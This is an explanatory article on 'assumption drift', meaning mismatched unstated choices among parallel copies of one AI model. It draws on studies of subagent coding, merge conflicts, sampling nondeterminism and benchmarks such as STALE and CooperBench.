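# Assumption drift among parallel copies of one AI model working on a shared task

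## What does it mean for copies of one model to work from different assumptions?

Assumption drift occurs when copies of one AI model work on a shared task from different assumptions. The instructions for a large task never cover everything, so each copy chooses some details for itself, such as a function's name, a date format or the meaning of a word, and builds on those choices. If two copies choose differently for the same detail, or hold different beliefs about the shared work, their pieces may not fit together, even if each piece is sound on its own.

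The problem now matters in practice because developers give large programming tasks to many copies at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a command that splits one large change into 5 to 30 pieces, according to the company's documentation. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code used an average of 134 helper copies per task on the hard tasks of one benchmark.

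### Copies and contexts

A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets through training. To answer a request, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The weights don't change during this process. Each running session is a copy of the model, also called an instance, and a company can run thousands of copies from the same weights at once. A copy that can also use tools, for example to open files and run commands, is an agent.

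Copies of one model share whatever training put into the weights, such as what the model knows about a programming language, which idioms it favours, and how it tends to read an ambiguous request. They do not share a context, which is the text a copy can see while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened, its messages and its own earlier steps. Each copy also samples its output at random, independently of the others. Each piece of text it generates becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference between copies can grow into a large one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts.

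Many systems put one copy, the orchestrator, in charge. It reads the whole request, divides it, writes a brief for each of its helpers, called subagents, and combines their results. Li and colleagues traced one such run, whose task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. The orchestrator first wrote the parts that every command would need, including a reader for sequence files and a build script. Then, 17.5 minutes in, it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents in a single batch and gave each subagent particular source files and the shared interface, the points where the pieces would have to connect.

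A subagent starts with much less information than its orchestrator. In the agent software that Anthropic documents, a subagent normally begins without the orchestrator's conversation, and the only content the orchestrator passes to it is a written prompt. If the orchestrator leaves an earlier decision out of that prompt, the subagent does not have it. The orchestrator, in turn, receives the subagent's final message but none of its intermediate steps. A "fork" instead begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far, but it then takes steps that its siblings do not see. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the copies to machines in a network, each with local memory and a partial view of the whole.

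### Branches, merging and tests

Copies that write code may also work in separate sets of files. Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by a version-control tool, nearly always Git. A branch is a line of edits that starts from an agreed version and doesn't change anyone else's files. Git can give each copy a worktree, a working directory with its own files and branch, so that, in Anthropic's example, one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug. Separate worktrees stop the copies from overwriting each other's edits, but they also mean that no copy sees what the others are writing unless someone tells it.

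Merging brings the branches back together. Git compares each branch with the version from which both started and applies both sets of changes. If the branches changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict that someone else must resolve. If the changes touch separate lines, Git combines them automatically, which is called a clean merge. Git only compares text and does not run the program, so checking whether the combined code works requires tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare its answer with an expected one.

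*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns these steps into a benchmark. Two agents start from the same repository, and each must add one feature whose description the other cannot read. They work in separate environments but can send each other messages. When both have finished, the evaluation merges their edits and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about half as often as a single agent given both features.

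### The Flappy Bird example

The argument about clashing assumptions predates these measurements. In June 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), a post about why multi-agent systems break. It gives a hypothetical example of an orchestrator told to clone Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. One subagent gets the moving background and another gets the bird. The background subagent misreads its brief and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other subagent's bird doesn't look like a game asset and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

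Yan argued that even if each subagent had the earlier context, which is the obvious fix for that failure, they might still return a bird and a background in completely different visual styles. Yan's principle was that "[a]ctions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Here both subagents understand the request, but drawing a background means choosing colours and a level of detail. The request specifies neither, and neither subagent can see what the other is drawing.

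Yan argued from engineering experience, reported no trials or failure rates, and conceded that the example may seem contrived. Part of the argument needs no data, because copying out the instructions cannot align choices that the instructions never mention. But measurement is needed to establish how often such choices clash and how much harm the clashes do. Yan's advice to rule out by default any design that breaks the principle rested on a judgement about both. Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) relaxed the advice for designs in which several agents contribute but only one writes.

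Assumption drift covers both Yan's clashing choices and cases where copies come to hold different beliefs about the shared work. Researchers who have since measured parts of it use the terms "semantic coordination", "specification gap" or "coordination gap". The word "drift" can mislead a little, because the copies may differ from the first step.

A difference in assumptions also doesn't always cause a failure. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had pairs of copies each write half of the same class (a bundle of data together with the functions that work on it) and ran an automatic detector for structural clashes between the halves. Some of the flagged pairs worked anyway. Two different ways of storing data can both satisfy the same interface.

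### Problems that look like drift

People who run agents also use "drift" to describe a single agent losing track of what it is doing over a long session. Yan's 2026 post discusses one form of this, "context rot", in which a model's decisions get worse as its context fills up with instructions, code and old output. Two copies can disagree without any context rot, even in their first minute, when their contexts are still short.

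When edits overlap, Git stops the merge and somebody has to look. But code can also merge without a conflict and then fail, and this is common too. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tasks that had to meet at a shared interface. In 53% of the failures, the code merged and then broke because the two halves differed on a name, a function's inputs or outputs, or the shape of the data. In their simplest example, a lookup function returns a list to a caller that expects a dictionary, a table in which each entry has a label. Clashing assumptions can also lie behind a conflict that Git reports, but in that case Git shows where to look.

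Divided work also contains ordinary coding errors. Mediratta and colleagues call it a competence failure when an agent's code fails its own tests, and an integration failure when each agent's code passes alone but every way of combining the two fails. When one agent was given both tasks, 92% of the failures were competence failures.

It takes some care to distinguish a mismatch between two agents' patches (sets of edits) from a fault in one of them. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) at first ran each patch against its own task's tests, and the merged code against the tests of both tasks. A patch that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like a mismatch between the two. So they discarded the agents' changes to test files, ran the same full set of tests every time, and counted only tests that pass with each patch alone and fail with both. Nearly all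 the apparent mismatches in their sample of reviewed changes to Django, a web framework, disappeared. Figures for "integration failures" from studies without such a control may be too high.

Users can also want incompatible things. If one developer asks for a sort that ignores capital letters and another asks for a sort that respects them, with no option to switch, two agents cannot satisfy both even with perfect knowledge of each other, and a person has to choose. Mediratta and colleagues study separate developers with separate requests. They label one family of tasks "contradictory", but they checked that every task in it has a solution that satisfies both developers. For example, one developer wants a sort that ignores capitals and the other wants descending order. Two independent edits to the sorting line conflict, but one well-written line can do both. Their results therefore apply to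 drift, although each agent answers to its own user instead of handling one part of a divided job.

### Where the mismatches come from

The experiments and case studies point to three sources. The examples here come from Li and colleagues and from Xia and colleagues:

- An open choice that two copies settle differently: one subagent returns file permissions as a whole number, while the subagent that writes the tests expects text such as "755".
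- Information that only one copy has: the task requires a package to export certain details about itself, the orchestrator leaves this out of the brief, and the subagent returns the export list unchanged.
- Information that has gone stale: one copy writes code that calls a helper function, while another copy adds a required input to that function.

Copies can also miss information that has to pass through an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a security subagent that finds an authentication flaw that matters to another subagent's analysis of the architecture. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and forward the finding, and details are often lost after several such handoffs.

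Staleness is unusual because every copy may have read correctly. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, the orchestrator had written and built a program when a subagent replaced its main file with a version that had a different layout. The orchestrator's beliefs about its own work had been true but were now outdated. It found the change and reconciled the two versions, and the program passed its test, but this took unplanned work.

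The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Copies that share everything they know still have to agree on choices nobody has made, and after agreeing they still have to update each other as facts change. Chacón Sartori tested open choices and missing information separately by varying whether the copies could see a class's constructor (the code that sets up its data) and, independently, whether one copy wrote the whole class or two copies split it. Hiding the constructor lowered the scores, and so did splitting the work, even when both copies could see the constructor. But Chacón Sartori created the disagreement by telling one copy to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries. The experiment therefore measures the damage that opposite choices do, but not how often two copies would make opposite choices without such instructions.

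It can be hard to tell from a finished project why a copy's assumptions differed from the others'. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) records a run with GPT-6.1 Sol in which a subagent called another subagent's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the module. A copy can make the same broken call because it guessed at an interface nobody had specified, never received a decision that the others had, or relied on an earlier version of the module.

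### Why most of the evidence comes from software

Cooperation is hard to grade, as Khatua and colleagues remark, but its product need not be, because a merged program either passes the tests for both features or does not. Branches also help by keeping the pieces separate until they are merged, so a researcher can test each piece alone and then the combination.

No such tool exists for prose. Anthropic's engineers note that research reports are free-form text and rarely have a single correct answer, and they used a language model and human testers to grade their own system's reports. Mieczkowski and colleagues used only programming tasks in their experiments, and they say their account still needs testing on text analysis, research synthesis and open-ended reasoning. So the rates from the software studies should not be applied to other kinds of work.

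Copies of one model can make different assumptions when their instructions leave something open. Anthropic's orchestrator at first sent subagents briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". That brief didn't specify a period, so one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Conflicting assumptions can be harder to spot than a duplicated search. Suppose two copies write chapters of a report on small businesses, and one defines "small" as fewer than 50 employees while the other uses fewer than 250. Every figure in each chapter matches its source. But the summary divides the job losses from one chapter by the total employment from the other, and the resulting percentage describes no actual group of firms. The two files merge without conflict, and there is no test that would catch the error.

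## Do identical copies make the same unstated choices?

Whether two copies set the same limit for a "small" business depends on how strongly the model favours one definition and what each copy has read before choosing. Chacón Sartori imposed opposite preferences on the copies, but other researchers have run one model many times on the same request and counted how often the results match. Copies agree much more often than people do, but how often they agree depends heavily on the kind of choice.

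### How copies come to differ

Suppose a copy needs a function that looks up a user. Either "getUser" or "fetchUser" would work as the name, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. (A real name consists of several word fragments, called tokens, but the principle is the same.) Because the software picks a name at random according to these probabilities, about one copy in ten writes "fetchUser", even though all the copies have the same weights and instructions. If another copy is writing code that calls "getUser", the combined program breaks.

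A setting called temperature controls how much these draws vary. High temperatures flatten the probabilities, low ones sharpen them, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that most providers use 1.0 by default, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them.

A single sampled token can also settle later choices. A copy that has written "fetchUser" will probably write "fetchOrder" later. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that some tokens act as forks, where choosing a different likely token significantly changes the outcome of the text that follows. At most other tokens, a likely alternative should change only the wording.

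For an agent, the early steps also determine what it reads. If one copy searches the repository for "user" and another searches for "account", they open different files and work from different evidence. When Yagubyan compared repeated runs of the same request, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that runs of Llama 3.1 70B diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

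When a job is divided, each subagent also gets its own brief, and *Code Roulette* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that typos, synonyms and paraphrases of one request can change the code a model writes. The copies then open different files, so their probabilities for the same choice differ even before sampling.

Computer arithmetic adds a smaller difference. Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the text should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

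A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server's chips split up additions, so a copy's output can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of chips can also change the output.

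Rounding can only change a choice when the two best tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top tokens when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. These rare changes add up over a long answer, and without the paper's proposed training method, 53.8% of the answers generated for a set of school maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions.

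Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of the additions. In Thinking Machines' test, doing so made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Copies could still disagree in ordinary use, because random sampling can change a choice even when the options are far from tied, and copies that have read different things can still choose differently.

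### The arithmetic of agreement

If a copy picks an option with probability p, two copies both pick it with probability p × p. Summing this over all the options gives the probability that the copies agree, Σp², which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call the self-agreement rate in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. For the function name, both copies write "getUser" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both write "fetchUser" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree with probability 0.82.

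Two copies that agree on a single choice with probability 0.82 will probably disagree somewhere in a task with many such choices. If they have to settle ten, each independent of the others, all ten match with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.14. Adding copies also makes a mismatch more likely. Ten copies all settle a single 0.9/0.1 choice the same way with probability 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.35.

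Copies with different contexts have different probabilities, p for one and q for the other, and the chance of agreement becomes Σpq. Suppose the second copy has read files full of functions whose names begin with "fetch", and now gives "getUser" a probability of 0.3 and "fetchUser" 0.7. The copies agree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so they disagree about twice as often as they agree, even though they have the same weights.

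Lowering the temperature helps copies that share a context to agree, but it makes these two agree less often. At a temperature of 0.5, the first copy's probabilities sharpen to about 0.99 and 0.01 and the second copy's to about 0.16 and 0.84, which reduces agreement to 0.16. At zero, they never agree, because each copy always chooses its most probable option and those options differ.

All of this assumes independent draws. That is reasonable for two copies that can't see each other's work, but much less so for the successive choices of one copy. In the extreme case, the first name a copy writes determines the other nine, and all ten match with probability 0.82 instead of 0.14. The average number of mismatches is 1.8 in both cases, but in the extreme case 18% of pairs have ten mismatches and the rest have none. Real tasks presumably fall between these two cases.

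The copies' choices also stop being independent once one copy can read another's work. Mehta kept the runs separate by using tools that store nothing between runs, and says a shared database modified by earlier runs would break the independence assumption. A shared repository would break it too, but this usually helps, since a copy that finds "fetchUser" in another copy's file will probably use it.

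Pooled figures can also mislead. If a model always stores identifiers as numbers in one project and always as text in another, its overall record is split evenly and Σp² is 0.5, even though two copies always agree within a project and never across projects. The formula also counts only whether two choices are the same, although some different choices are compatible and some identical ones cause trouble.

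### Evidence that copies diverge

Mehta ran four models on 200 questions that require facts from several documents, ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could only search for a document, retrieve it, or finish with an answer, but ten runs on one question still produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The other two models fell in between.

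Yagubyan looked at which parts of a run vary when a model repeats a task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each made ten attempts at every one of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87, while the details passed to the tools, such as search words, date formats and the text of messages, scored 0.69. For deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the score for details fell to 0.52.

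Variation in these details did not predict whether a run failed, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is a fair conclusion about an agent working alone, which only has to be consistent with itself. It is less reassuring for parallel copies, because a date format that does no harm within one run can make its output incompatible with another run's.

*What Prompts Don't Say*, an earlier study by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), shows which unstated details models tend to fill in. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, then checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and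 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

These percentages measure how well the model guesses unstated requirements. They don't translate directly into agreement, because two copies that both omit the weather warning have made the same choice. The variation across prompts is more informative about drift. The prompts for a task differed only in which requirements they listed. When a prompt left a requirement out, the rate at which the model met it varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Subagents' briefs differ in much the same way, so a sentence about one matter in one brief may change how that copy handles something else.

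Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. These models are now old, and stronger models guessed more, so the exact rates have probably changed. Their comparison of model versions is still a useful warning. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A team that mixes versions of "the same" model therefore loses some of their shared habits.

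### Evidence that copies agree

Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models to name things: a city, a colour, a flower, a positive number and eight others. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match the answer of an unseen partner, or to avoid matching it. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, and no run could see any other. These are the average agreement rates:

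| Partners | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model agreed about four times as often as people did when neither had a reason to agree. The models also adjusted sensibly when they had to match a partner. They chose the number 1 in 78.8% of their answers, up from 5.8% when any number would do, presumably because 1 stands out as the first positive number.

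Trying to match didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself 89% of the time when it just answered, and 79% of the time when it tried to match. One possible reason is that reasoning about the partner gives two copies more chances to diverge. In a follow-up without a partner, an instruction to think thoroughly lowered average self-agreement from 57% to 45%.

Knowing that the partner was a copy made surprisingly little difference. In the main experiment, each model knew only that its partner was another language model. When the researchers told models instead that the partner was an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points among those trying to match and fell by 2.0 points among those trying to differ. The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers did. Telling subagents in their brief that their siblings are copies would probably achieve little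 by itself, at least for these models, most of which are from 2024 and 2025.

Ballestero and colleagues partly fixed the failure to differ by having models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, less than half as often as copies that only tried to differ.

Naming a flower is very different from designing an interface, and the questions came with no context. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show how much the type of question matters. They tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, with the answers in three random orders. The instructions were either to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with a partner.

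The models agreed more than people did when they only had to pick an answer, but the difference was smaller when they had to guess or coordinate. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better, often by choosing an answer with some cultural meaning. Players from the same model family agreed substantially more than players from different families.

More reasoning didn't improve the results. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Choosing the first option makes copies agree only if they see the options in the same order, and subagents that find their options in different files have no common order.

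Copies of one model also tend to write similar whole programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs using a similarity score from 0 to 1. In C++, two programs from the same model scored 0.76 on average, and two programs from different models scored 0.55. Same-model averages ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5 to 0.88 for Gemma3. Two programs that score 0.88 can still use incompatible function names, so a high score doesn't guarantee that two halves of a program will work together.

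Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports cases of agents making the same choices in longer tasks. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Two randomly chosen agents had at least a 35% chance of sharing a branch name, although a name can be almost any string. In a writing workshop that set no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although those agents could talk to each other, the ones with similar projects ran into similar failures.

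Anthropic presents these as examples, not rates, and expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ. But the examples show that agreement can itself be a problem. A shared repository can hold only one branch with a given name, and a team gains little when many agents each build a ray tracer. In another experiment, the same uniformity led agents to flood a shared job queue. Copies need to differ in their choices of names, tasks and shares of a limited resource, and the figures from Ballestero and colleagues suggest that models are worse at this than people.

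### When the copies agree on the wrong reading

A developer who suspects that a request is ambiguous might give it to several copies and compare their programs. If the programs behave differently, the request needs clarifying. If they all behave the same, the request may still be ambiguous, although several published techniques for catching ambiguous requests treat it as clear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that conclusion. They used versions of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to ten programs for each of 378 tasks at a temperature of 0.8. Richter and Papadakis stopped sampling as soon as two programs gave different results on the same inputs. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending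 on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs gave the same results, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the flaw.

Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. It does no harm if the copies settle on what the user meant. But on 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, the model collapsed and none of its programs passed the original tests. The same happened on a little over a tenth of the original tasks. One original MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the tests required the largest whole number, and the description doesn't specify which.

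The upper figure of 55% deserves some caution because the "right" answer is whatever the original description meant, and a model that reads a contradictory version may be unable to work that out. The match between the programs matters more for parallel copies, and it doesn't depend on which reading was right. Comparing programs can still be useful, since the flawed descriptions made them less consistent on average.

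Ten matching programs also don't prove that a task has only one reading. If a model adopts a second reading 10% of the time, the probability that ten samples all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, again about 0.35. Some of the collapsed tasks would therefore still produce differing programs in a larger team. With 25 samples instead of ten, the collapsed share fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 samples per task to be 95% confident that any unseen reading has a probability below 1%.

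Agents that look things up can be consistently wrong too. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different action sequences. According to Mehta, an early wrong action sets the course for the rest of the run, and the copies tend to take the same wrong action. A majority vote among three runs therefore raised accuracy by at most two percentage points for any of the four models.

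Agreement between runs is still a reason for somewhat more confidence in an answer, and disagreement is a good reason to look closer. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model's runs followed one or two sequences and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both errors and disagreement.

When all the copies misread a request in the same way, their assumptions have not drifted and their pieces fit together, so checks for mismatches between the pieces will not find the error. If one copy writes the code and another writes the tests, the code will probably pass. A copy that reviews the work may also share the misreading.

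### Obvious defaults and local context

Some technical choices have a default so strong that copies can safely leave it unstated. Amplifying, a research firm, sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tool, such as "how do i deploy this?", in four small starter projects. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports that Claude Code picked GitHub Actions for automated testing in 94% of the cases with an identifiable choice, and Stripe for payments in 91%. At 94%, two picks drawn at random agree about 88% of the time. But for live updates, no approach accounted for more than 21% of picks.

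The project affected Claude Code's choices more than the wording of the request did. For deployment, it chose the hosting service Vercel in every JavaScript project where its choice was clear, and it chose Railway 82% of the time in the Python project. Pooling these results makes its choices look inconsistent, though it has a strong default in each project.

Copies whose choices get the same label can also differ in the details. When the Python project needed a login system, Claude Code always wrote its own. The survey counts this as complete agreement, but two copies that each write half of a login system still have to agree on how long a session lasts and what an error looks like.

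In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to separate the effects of models' defaults from those of context. Two Claude agents and two GPT agents had to add an endpoint, an address where other programs can request data, to a small task-management application. The researchers studied six choices that each had two acceptable solutions, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. They first removed all the endpoints so the agents had no examples to follow. All four agents then favoured the same solution for each of the six choices.

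Next the researchers restored the endpoints, rewrote them to use the opposite solution, and told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. The agents did so in 359 of 360 trials. A few files of example code almost completely overrode a default that even different companies' models share. This helps parallel copies if the repository is consistent, because every copy then picks up the same convention.

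Real repositories often mix conventions, so a copy's choices can depend on which files it works near. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having the application's task code and project code follow different conventions. An agent extending the task code adopted a solution 96% of the time when only the three existing task files used it, and 4% of the time when only the three project files did. In some settings, changing which task files contained the examples, but not the number of examples, changed adoption from 0% to 100%.

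Zhu and colleagues ran one agent at a time, but their averages suggest how two copies would behave together. Suppose the task files use text identifiers, the project files use numbers, and an orchestrator gives one copy the tasks and another the projects. If each copy follows the surrounding code at the measured rates, the two will choose the same identifier type with probability 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.08. If both copies extend the task code instead, that probability is 0.92. In the first case, each copy is doing what a careful programmer would do with the same files, and the mismatch does no damage until someone writes code that handles tasks and projects together.

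Shared habits can therefore replace coordination when a choice has one strong default, the copies see the same relevant files, and the job needs their choices to match. An orchestrator takes a small risk by not specifying the payment service, but a much larger one by not specifying an identifier format in a repository that already uses two. If each copy needs its own branch name, shared habits make conflicts more likely. The chances of agreement on each choice multiply, so even small risks become serious in a job with dozens of unstated choices.

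The limit for a "small" business depends on local context in the same way. Each copy will probably use the limit in its own sources, and it has no reason to mention this because those sources didn't require it to choose between limits.

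## How can pieces that each pass their tests fail when combined?

When a copy tests its own branch, it doesn't run the code that other copies are still writing, so an assumption can hold throughout the branch but be false in the merged program. Xia and colleagues give a small example in the paper introducing STALE, their benchmark for such failures.

### The price that stays at 100

In the example, a service reads prices from a database and writes new prices back to it. Worker A makes reading faster by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of each price the first time it is requested and returns that copy for later requests. The copy goes out of date when the price changes, so A also edits the existing update function to delete the copy after every change.

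Worker B starts from the same original code and adds a function that updates many prices at once. B can't see A's cache, so the new function writes only to the database, which is enough in the original code.

Git merges the two patches cleanly because they touch separate lines. But the merged program can now go wrong:

1. The database holds a price of 100, and the cache is empty.
2. Someone asks for the price. The program reads 100 from the database and keeps a copy.
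3. A bulk update changes the price in the database to 80.
4. Someone asks for the price again. The program finds the copy and returns 100.

Together, the patches break the rule that each price change must clear the stored copy. A rule like this, which every part of a system must keep, is called an invariant. A's patch introduced the rule, so B couldn't have found it in the original code, and A applied it to the only function that changed prices at the time. Databases have a similar anomaly, called write skew, in which two transactions each keep a rule but together break it.

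Ordinary tests could miss this fault even after the merge. A's tests would probably read a price, change it with the old update function and read it again. B's tests would run a bulk update and then read the result. If the cache is empty when each test begins, all of them still pass. The wrong price appears only when the program reads a price, changes it through a bulk update and reads it again. B had little reason to test that sequence, because in the original code reading a price had no effect on later reads.

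### Kinds of silent inconsistency

A silent inconsistency is a mismatch that survives a clean merge and each piece's own tests. Human programmers produce them too, and several of the examples below come from human projects. They fall into six rough kinds:

- Names: one branch renames a function from "mult" to "multiply", while the other adds a call to "mult". Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*.
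- Required arguments: in Spark, a Java web framework, one developer added an input to a method and updated the existing calls. Another developer had meanwhile written a new call in the old form, as da Silva, Borba and Pires (2022) describe in *Build Conflicts in The Wild*.
- Return types and data shapes: in another project that da Silva and colleagues studied, one developer stored a method's result as text. Another developer switched to a newer library, in which the same method returns a more general type of object.
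- Units and defaults: one copy sets a time limit of 30, meaning seconds, and another copy's code reads the number as milliseconds. Or one copy makes a search leave out archived tasks by default, while another copy's report relies on the search to include them.
- Invariants: *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015) describes a logging library in which one branch adds a filter to the method that records a single message. The other branch changes the method that records several messages at once, so that it no longer uses the single-message method, and those messages bypass the filter.
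- Duties that each side leaves to the other: one copy writes a sign-up form and expects the storage code to reject invalid addresses. Another copy writes the storage code and expects the form to have done it.

If two lines of a program do the same job, each of two branches can safely delete a different one, but the merge may delete both. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example, inspired by a merge in the Jsoup project, in which each branch removed a different line and a test then failed on the merged code.

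Some of these mismatches are much easier to find than others. In Java, a missing name, a missing argument or an incompatible type usually stops the merged program from compiling, so somebody notices at once. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Python and Ruby don't check in advance whether a method exists, so a call to a missing one fails only when a test or a user triggers it. Wrong units, broken invariants and neglected duties are harder to catch in any language, because every call is valid and the program just gives a wrong answer. Conflicts that make a running program misbehave may be rarer than those that stop it from compiling, but they are also harder to detect. For *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021), researchers collected only 4 of the first kind and 100 of the second.

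Identical choices can also break a merge. In 5 of the 239 build conflicts that da Silva and colleagues classified, both branches had added something with the same name, such as a test method, and Java rejects the duplicate. The human developers had probably copied code from one branch to the other. Copies of one model could produce such duplicates independently, because they often choose the same names.

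### Counting failures that only the combination causes

To measure interference between two patches, Xia and colleagues run one set of tests three times: on patch A alone, on patch B alone and on the merged code. If F with a subscript stands for the set of tests that fail in each case, the measure is

Δ = |F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

which is the number of tests that fail on the merged code but on neither patch alone. Suppose there are ten tests. Patch A fails test 3, patch B fails test 7, and the merged code fails tests 3, 7 and 9. Then Δ is 1, because only test 9 needed both patches to fail.

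The calculation can overcount interference if the tests differ between runs, as they did in STALE's first grading procedure. Suppose test 7 belongs to A's task, and the grader checks patch B only against B's own tests. The grader then misses B's failure on test 7 until the merged run, and Δ rises to 2 even though patch B breaks that test on its own. The agents' edits to test files added to the false interference because they could keep the benchmark's hidden tests from applying the same way each time.

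The researchers use the same tests throughout and include a pair of patches only if each passes its own task's tests. They then merge those exact patches, because a fresh run could produce a different patch and the difference might look like interference.

Δ still depends on what the tests cover. A single defect may cause three new test failures, and a mismatch that no test covers adds nothing to Δ. The tests that A and B would probably write for the price service would give a Δ of zero, even though the program can return the wrong price.

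### STALE's three groups of tasks

In the synthetic tasks, Xia and colleagues added four small helper functions to Django and asked an agent to write functions that call them. A script played the other worker and changed zero to four of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing their return type. The researchers ran each setting eight times.

When helpers were renamed or given new arguments, the number of failures equalled the number of changed helpers in every trial. An agent that saw the changes before starting had no such failures, but it averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type had changed.

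The researchers then gave agents a message of about 130 tokens that described the changes, without showing them the new code. Mean interference fell from 2.50 to 0.04. Since 2.50 is also the average of one, two, three and four, practically every changed helper caused a failure without the message. Those failures were nearly inevitable because the task required the agent to call a helper whose interface the script then changed. Agents nearly always used an accurate notice correctly, which is the more informative finding.

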